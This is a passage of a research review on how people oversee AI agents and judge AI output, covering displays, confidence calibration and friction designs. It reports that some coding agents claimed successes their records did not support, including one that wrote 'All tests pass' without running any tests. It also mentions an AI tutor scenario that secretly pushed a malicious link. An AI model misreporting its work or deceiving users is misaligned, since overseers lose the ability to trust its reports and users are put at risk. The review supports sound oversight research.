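Trials in real clinics are poorly suited to comparing displays. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that a missed cancer stays unknown until it appears on a later scan or causes symptoms, and that ethics limits how far researchers can alter a patient's care. Such trials would also have to be very large. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and the AI misses one of the six, a trial that needed 350 AI errors for each of two displays, like the ideal experiment outlined earlier, would have to screen 700,000 women.

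## Does confidence track accuracy when people review the work of AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, for example by searching websites, editing files or running programs. Reviewing its work is a less well-defined job than reading a mammogram, where a radiologist has one set of images and one main question, which a biopsy can eventually settle. The agent's result may be a single price or thousands of lines of code, and the reviewer often wasn't watching while it worked.

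Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that, besides checking the finished work, they set controls in advance, plan with the agent and monitor it as it works. But most experiments on agent displays concern review after the work is done, which is also when people review it if they want to do something else while the agent runs.

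### Why an agent's work is hard to check

Most agents leave a trace, a record of the steps they took to reach the result, but much of it is useless to a reviewer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through the traces of 96 web tasks by hand. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but only about 3 mattered for checking the answer. The rest were mostly failed attempts, dead ends and page loading.

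*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final report made four claims about them. On average, a report referred to one action in eleven. Some reports also claimed successes that the record didn't support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running any tests. The further agents strayed from their original plan, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than what they had done.

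It is unclear how common unsupported claims are, because the language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to check the claims often credited agents with work that a human reader couldn't find in the record.

Agents also make decisions about details that their users didn't think to specify. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if it visited four times a year. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and Washington State residents could get a different price, so the agent had to pick one, and its user might have picked another. A user can't establish that the final figure is right by checking the arithmetic or any other single step.

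### Missing small errors in a long record

The aquarium question came from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, in which an agent operates a web browser and the user can watch, approve actions or take over. Magentic-UI lists every step, with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once, as a busy user might.

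Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

Another participant was ordering a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

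Some participants noticed a problem and accepted it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. That decision may be sensible, but it makes errors harder to count because people differ on what is good enough.

### Three ways to summarize a trace

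In the second study, participants judged finished results using three new designs:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A short text explained the answer, with linked phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A list set out the requirements that a right answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

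The full trace was always available as well.

| Design | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average seconds per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Linked citations | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 |

These percentages come from very few verdicts. They correspond to people catching 9 of 23 wrong results with the flowchart and 15 of 23 with the list. If the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven (Fisher's exact test). Each design was also tested on different tasks, so the list's tasks may have had errors that were easier to catch. People also spent over two minutes longer on each result with the list, which alone could explain the improvement.

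The list may still have helped. A flowchart can show that the agent looked up ticket prices, but not that the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington, unless someone writes the assumption down. One participant liked the list because it showed what the agent had failed to find. Participants also went back to the original trace more often with the list (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Some complained that the list was disconnected from the agent's process, which may be why they went back to the trace.

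### Accepting a result because the process looks reasonable

Six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong result because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

Checking an agent's process is useful because a bad process is a good reason to reject the result. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the person who wrote a review had a child, as the task required. But a good process is much weaker evidence that the result is right. An agent can open the aquarium's website, look up the prices and multiply by four whether it finds the youth price or guesses it.

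Suppose the process looks reasonable for 95% of right results and 80% of wrong ones. If half of the results are wrong, as in many of these experiments, seeing a reasonable process raises the chance that a result is right only from 50% to 54%. The experienced LinkQ users who believed an answer because the query had the structure they expected made a similar mistake.

The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the lowest catch rate. This fits the explanation but can't confirm it, because the tasks differed.

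### More confidence, but no more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them. Other links opened the original websites. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

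Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with a version of the original display. They had about five minutes per result and could search the web. Half of the results were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 of 48 verdicts. The paper's averages imply the following breakdown:

| Result and verdict | Verdicts, original display | Confidence (1–7) | Verdicts, new interface | Confidence (1–7) |
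|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Wrong, accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Right, accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Right, rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. Accuracy improved only because people rejected two fewer correct results with the new interface, a difference that could easily be chance. The new interface may still save time, since people who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with it, compared with 271 with the original.

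The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original display, people were much less confident in the wrong results they accepted than in the right ones (3.64 against 5.05), so low confidence in an accepted result was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both (4.82 for wrong results and 4.71 for right ones). Across all verdicts, average confidence in correct verdicts was about 4.5 with either display, but confidence in mistaken verdicts rose from 3.3 with the original display to 4.8 with the new interface.

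In this small sample, confidence tracked accuracy with the original display but not with the new interface. If a company had rechecked only the verdicts its reviewers doubted, it would have been more likely to catch the missed errors with the original display. This experiment comes closer than any other on agents to showing the false confidence seen with Interface C.

### How certain these differences are

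Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. This lets readers compare effects measured on different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

For the errors people missed, average confidence was 1.18 points higher with the new display (SD 0.98) than with the original (SD 1.63). The standardized difference, corrected for small samples (Hedges' g), was 0.85 for confidence but only 0.18 for accuracy.

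Both figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface might make people moderately worse at judging results or much better. Accuracy did not clearly improve, but the study was far too small to rule out an improvement.

The interval for missed errors is also probably too narrow, because it treats 22 verdicts from at most 12 people as independent. If naturally confident people happened to miss more of the errors with the new interface, average confidence on missed errors would rise without anyone becoming more confident.

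A second experiment makes the rise in confidence more believable. Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and shows them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place and the key evidence highlighted. A user who sees that the agent searched for apartments in the wrong town can correct the search on that page. Fourteen people checked eight results, four of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and a display of the agent's answer with source links. Both versions included the trace.

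With HANSEL, people's average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 (p < 0.001), but the share of correct final answers did not rise significantly (from 75.0% to 82.1%). When the agent was wrong, people gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Yet they rated HANSEL much more highly for helping them identify problems (4.00 out of 5, compared with 2.57). They also spent less time on a correct answer (130 seconds, compared with 168).

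Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, because a live web page is better evidence than an agent's description of it. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for the errors people missed, so we can't tell how much was justified. They observed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without checking whether those actions were correct.

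### Check marks that repeat the agent's claims

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the higher confidence. They had added the marks by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly listed as met still got a green check mark. Like the "totals verified" tick in the shop example, these marks looked like independent checks but only repeated the agent's claims. One participant complained about the marks, "It just seems like it's 100% confident."

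This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because there was no version of the interface without the marks. The highlights, the links and people's own checks may also have raised confidence. Nine of the 12 participants checked parts of the work that had a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and people often missed an error elsewhere. They may have felt that they had tested the whole answer. A checklist that looks finished could also discourage questions, as Anthropic suggested about polished work in its AI Fluency Index.

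An easy experiment would be to remove the marks and keep everything else the same. Another useful one would be to show marks only after a separate system has compared the agent's claim with the original web page.

### Less trust, but no more editing

If displays can make people too confident, one that points out possible problems in a model's answers might make them more careful. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display with 26 NASA researchers, who edited a language model's drafts about four papers on Mars exploration and could question the model about the papers as they worked. The interface, also called PaperTrail, split the model's answers into separate claims and matched them to claims and evidence in the papers. It also used red cards to show relevant claims that the model had left out. Most displays give reviewers no way to notice such omissions.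 The comparison version linked sentences to source passages, as many commercial tools do.

Participants' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail (p = 0.015), but they left about as much of the draft unchanged as with the ordinary version. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the scores were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary version. Participants' confidence in their own work didn't change significantly.

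The researchers aimed for each task to take about 20 minutes, and more than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and several complained that it was slow. They may therefore have become more suspicious without having time to act on their suspicion. Skitka's students, who followed an aid they distrusted, were in a similar position.

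However, the amount of editing is a poor measure of how well people check. Someone who verifies a paragraph and finds it correct will leave it alone, and so will someone who never reads it. The study shows that a display can lower trust without increasing editing, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't measure how many errors remained in the final texts. PaperTrail may have helped people change the right sentences without changing more of them.

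### Finding a fact in a trace and judging a result

Other new interfaces have produced much larger improvements, but on a different task. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office, with timelines and logs of its activity. Eight people answered questions about what agents had done, such as how they had spent their time and what files they had produced. They took 38% less time per question with AgentGUI than with an existing dashboard (90 seconds compared with 145) and answered more questions correctly (93% compared with 80%).

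*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram and marks failed ones in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They answered 95% correctly with the diagram and 76% with an ordinary text log, and they took less than half as long with the diagram.

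| Interface | What people had to do | Correct | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | Find facts in a trace | 80% → 93% | 145 → 90 |
| VibeTrace | Explain steps and locate errors | 76% → 95% | 100 → 44 |
| HANSEL | Check a result and correct it if necessary | 75% → 82% | 168 → 130 (correct answers only) |
| Linked requirements and assumptions | Accept or reject a result | 73% → 77% | 233 → 221 |

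The first two tasks have answers in the trace. For example, a reviewer can look up what price the agent used for the two-year-old, and a good display should make this quicker. Judging whether that price was right is different, because it depends on the aquarium's prices and on what the family wants. A reviewer may need to understand the trace before judging the result, but can understand every step and still accept a wrong answer.

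VibeTrace's questions about errors come closer to real review, but asking people where the error is reveals that there is one. A reviewer at work has to suspect an error first. The mathematics students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had to judge whether each solution was right, but they could work out the answer from the problem itself.

The red marks have a similar limit, because they only show that an action failed, such as a command that returned an error message. When an agent makes up a missing price, every action may succeed, so nothing is marked. A marked failure can also be harmless. One VibeTrace user examined a failed web search and found that it hadn't affected the result, because later searches had worked.

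In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent whose code was either correct, visibly broken or silently defective, meaning that the automatic checks didn't catch the defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. A better trace display would probably help most with the failures that people already tend to notice.

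### What a larger study would have to measure

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study had 24 verdicts on wrong results for each display, compared with about 350 in the ideal experiment outlined earlier. Measuring how confident people are when they miss errors would also require a larger sample. If the true effect were 0.4 instead of 0.85, a study would need about 100 missed errors with each display, or about 215 verdicts on wrong results at the third study's miss rate. It would need more if some people miss many errors.

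A seven-point scale is also too vague to measure calibration, because a rating of 4.82 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. Participants should instead give the probability that each result is correct, as in the worked example with Interface C.

Researchers should also record what people looked at. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how attentive people feel, what they do, and whether their checks could reveal the problem. Some of their participants ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had that evidence but misread it. A link to the right evidence might help those who never produced it, but those who misread it would need help interpreting it.

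Palod and colleagues paid participants for each correct verdict, which would encourage them to take the task seriously. But a careful participant in an experiment may behave very differently from a busy employee. Many people in the third study redid the agent's task in their own browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. One solution would be to pay for each result reviewed and deduct money for each mistake, so that checking takes up valuable time, as it does at work.

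Finally, researchers need to find out what each participant would count as correct. Before showing the aquarium result, they could ask whether the family lives in Washington and which days it would visit. Otherwise, the same answer could be right for one participant and wrong for another, and they would record a sensible disagreement as a missed error.

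## Should an interface make checking easier or accepting harder?

Checking an AI's results takes time away from other work. Both sides of the debate agree that people often accept wrong answers under this pressure, but they disagree about the remedy. Some researchers want displays that make checking quick enough to be worth the effort. Others doubt that people will check even when it is easy, and want the interface to make them think before they can accept an answer.

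### Weighing the effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue for easier checking. They see overreliance as a choice rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, often without noticing. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

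Suppose someone is solving a series of mazes with help from an AI that is right 80% of the time. A right answer earns 10 points, and each minute of effort takes away 1 point. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort and earns 8 points on average. An easy maze takes half a minute to solve and a hard one takes 5 minutes. Checking the AI's route takes half a minute if it is drawn on the maze, but 4 minutes for a hard maze if it is written as directions. In one check out of five, the person finds a mistake and then has to solve the maze as well.

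| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check the AI's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, drawn route | 8 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Hard maze, drawn route | 8 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Hard maze, written directions | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, but a right answer earns 50 points | 40 | 45 | 45 |

The drawn route makes little difference in an easy maze, which the person can solve alone, but in a hard maze it makes checking the AI's answer the best choice. The written directions don't help because following them takes almost as long as solving the maze. If a right answer is worth enough, even slow checking is better than accepting the AI's answer unchecked.

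A more accurate AI makes checking less worthwhile. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, accepting its route through a hard maze earns 9.8 points and checking the drawn route earns 9.4. Checking then earns more only if a right answer is worth more than 30 points. This may be one reason people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In many jobs a missed error also harms a patient or customer, so accepting without checking can be bad for that person even when it makes sense for the reviewer.

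### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory on online workers, using mazes with four possible exits. Their simulated AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study. Whenever it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the AI's chosen exit alone or the exit with the route highlighted. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the route. In the small and medium mazes, the route made no clear difference. This fits the theory, but the estimates for the small and medium mazes were so uncertain that the route could have helped as much there as in the largest ones.

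The later experiments are more convincing. Another 170 people got the route as a list of words, such as "left, up, right". In medium and hard mazes, they accepted wrong answers more often than people with the highlighted route, and about as often as people with no explanation. So adding an explanation doesn't always increase trust. In another experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger.

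Fifteen people used a display that turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect the crossing could reject the route without asking anyone. The result shows that people act on an error once they can see it, though an interface can seldom point to the error so directly.

Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because every wrong route crosses a wall. In the fact-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues, people were fastest when they had an AI's explanation, but they also caught the fewest errors. A display has to help people find errors quickly, and an explanation may not do that even if it is quick to read.

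### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that people decide whether to follow an AI's advice based on a general impression of its competence, instead of examining each explanation. Their remedy is cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgments at the moment of decision. Some doctors do this with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs."

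The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize that ingredient in the photograph and suggested removing another.

Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others added friction:

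- People chose an answer first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, much as radiologists queried hidden marks in the mammography experiments.

The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| Measure | No AI | Ordinary designs | Designs with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
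| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Friction reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong. But people without AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs with friction didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

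Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that friction made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with friction. That difference could be chance, but it is consistent with part of friction's effect being to make people more suspicious of every suggestion, as Interface B did in the worked example.

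This matters more when the AI is better. Suppose these rates stayed the same with an AI that was wrong on 5 outputs in 100. With friction, people would make one more right choice among those five, but about five fewer among the other 95. A 30-second wait for each output would also add 50 minutes in total. People may well respond differently to a better AI, but friction that reduces overreliance won't necessarily improve a company's results.

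### Who liked friction and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This conclusion rests mainly on correlations. People did better when the AI was wrong if they trusted and liked the design less. On average, they rated the designs with friction as more complex, but their ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences were not statistically significant. The correlations may also partly reflect differences between people, since someone who distrusts the AI is likely to catch more of its errors with any design.

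The researchers also compared people who enjoy mental effort (those with a high "need for cognition") with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, friction significantly raised the share of right choices about what to remove in both groups, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy effort and from 9% to 26% among the others. But only the first group got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a good replacement. They improved from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%. Friction seems to help both groups notice an error, but noticing it is less useful to people who then struggle to find the right answer.

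People who enjoy mental effort benefited most from the designs with friction, but they trusted and liked them significantly less than the ordinary designs. Other people rated both about the same.

A more focused kind of friction is to ask people what they expect to see. Koonchanok et al. (2023) found that people made fewer false discoveries when they drew the pattern they expected before seeing the data. They were interpreting data rather than checking an AI's work, but the method would be easy to add to a dashboard. Instead of writing down a rough total, the shop manager could sketch the year's sales, then start checking wherever the AI's chart differs greatly from the sketch.

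### Answering parts of a question

People could also answer part of a question instead of judging the AI's whole answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, using 122 questions on which the model had little confidence. Some people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Others saw the question split into subtasks and answered those the model was unsure about. The model then combined all the subtask answers into a final answer.

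| Help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The AI's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's answers improved accuracy significantly only when the model was right. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of overreliance, which they did not find with subtasks. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time, but they were still slightly more accurate than without help.

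The subtasks avoided the uneven benefit only because they had no clear benefit. It is also uncertain whether hiding the model's answers made any difference, because the paper is inconsistent about whether they were hidden. It reports in one place that people worked on the subtasks without seeing the model's answers, but it describes an interface that shows an AI answer beside each subtask.

The worst failures came when people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. With subtasks, every final answer to these questions was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model split the question into ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so checking all ten carefully would not have helped anyone reach the right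 answer.

### Showing evidence before the answer

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) makes answers harder to accept and easier to check. It is a tool for food scientists that answers questions from a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases. It first shows a summary of the evidence beside a diagram of the links. To see the answer, users have to tick a box saying they have reviewed the evidence. They can also open the sentence in a scientific paper that a link came from, or correct the search and run it again.

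The design came out of a study in which five students used an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence. The researchers had planted errors, but the students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for anything that supported it. One stopped after checking "a couple of strings of information".

Six food scientists then tried VArify, and some traced problems to their source. One questioned a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, a chemical found in turmeric. In the original paper, researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries as a treatment. The same scientist noticed that a search on heart disease had returned very little, and found that the system had looked up "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition.

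The delayed answer and the tick box, which were meant to make accepting harder, were less successful. One participant found the delay confusing, two sometimes overlooked the box, and people can tick it without reading anything. The study didn't measure how many errors people caught or compare VArify with another display, and the paper doesn't claim that VArify improves checking or reduces overreliance. The paper also warns that a language model writes the summary, so readers may miss whatever the summary leaves out.

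VizCopilot (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes checking easier without making accepting harder. It gives a workplace chatbot a map of the company's files, grouped by topic, and highlights the files behind each answer. The researchers tested it with 14 people, using invented records for a company of about 1,000 employees. When asked about an employee, the chatbot merged information about people with the same name. Ten of the 14 noticed this by looking at the files.

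That is a good result, because this error would be hard to notice in a fluent biography. But the study doesn't report how many people noticed it with the chatbot alone, and everyone used the chatbot alone first, so they had some practice by then. Participants said that seeing the files gave them more trust and confidence, but the study can't show whether this was justified. They were also less likely to check when a request felt simple, and they often misjudged which requests were simple. For example, "Who is Liam Johnson?" looks simple, but it was one of the questions that produced a merged employee.

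### Whether people check without prompting

Easier checking helps only if people choose to check. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources.

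People probably check less than they say. The novices in *Vibe Visualizing* hardly ever tried to verify the charts ChatGPT made for them. The survey's question may also have made checking sound like the responsible answer.

The reasons people gave for not checking fit the cost-benefit theory well. Some used AI only for unimportant things, some trusted it, and some thought checking defeated the purpose of using it. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." That person might check if it were easier, but might switch to a different tool if the interface forced them to wait.

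About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. This saves effort, but a polished display can make a wrong answer look normal. Kelley and colleagues also found that people disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew, but liked advice to double-check. Some wanted to know how, and an interface could show them by linking to the right evidence.

Interviews that Anthropic published in September 2026 cover much more experienced users. Anthropic invited people taking its AI courses to talk about how they check Claude's work, and 129 took part. About half (51%) described comparing the work with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person's opinion. That figure is probably higher than it would be among ordinary users, because the participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at using AI, and most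 used it daily.

Anthropic had expected time pressure to be the main obstacle, but participants most often named a lack of expertise. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice. A lack of expertise weakens both remedies, because people gain little from a link to evidence they can't interpret or from answering first on a subject they know nothing about.

People gave 18 accounts of errors they had missed, and half of those people said the experience had changed how they worked. Some began approving each step of a long task, and some made Claude quote its source before giving a recommendation. People may therefore accept friction more readily when they choose it themselves and know which mistake it should prevent.

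### Choosing where to add friction

Buçinca and colleagues suggest adding friction only where it is likely to improve a decision. This would save time and annoy people less, but the software would need to predict which outputs are wrong. Xu and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence could predict this. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well on a mixed set of questions, but did no better than chance on the questions about suspicious behavior. A system that added friction only when confidence was low would miss the mistakes the model made with high confidence.

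A safer rule is to base friction on how much harm a mistake could do, which people can often judge in advance. The shop manager could read most of the dashboard without interruption but have to enter a sales estimate before using the dashboard to order stock. In the maze example, a higher reward made slow checking worthwhile, and a large order does the same. For everything else, it is better to offer quick checks, such as a link from each total to the orders behind it.

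Easier checking does little to help people notice omissions, such as orders the AI has dropped or a question it never asked. Making output harder to accept can help if it makes people say what they expect. Two of VArify's users thought the evidence on heart disease was incomplete because they knew enough to expect more foods. A manager who expects a fifth of sales to come from new customers will notice if the dashboard shows none. But this works only for people who know enough to have an expectation, and many of the people Anthropic interviewed were using Claude for work they didn't know how to judge.
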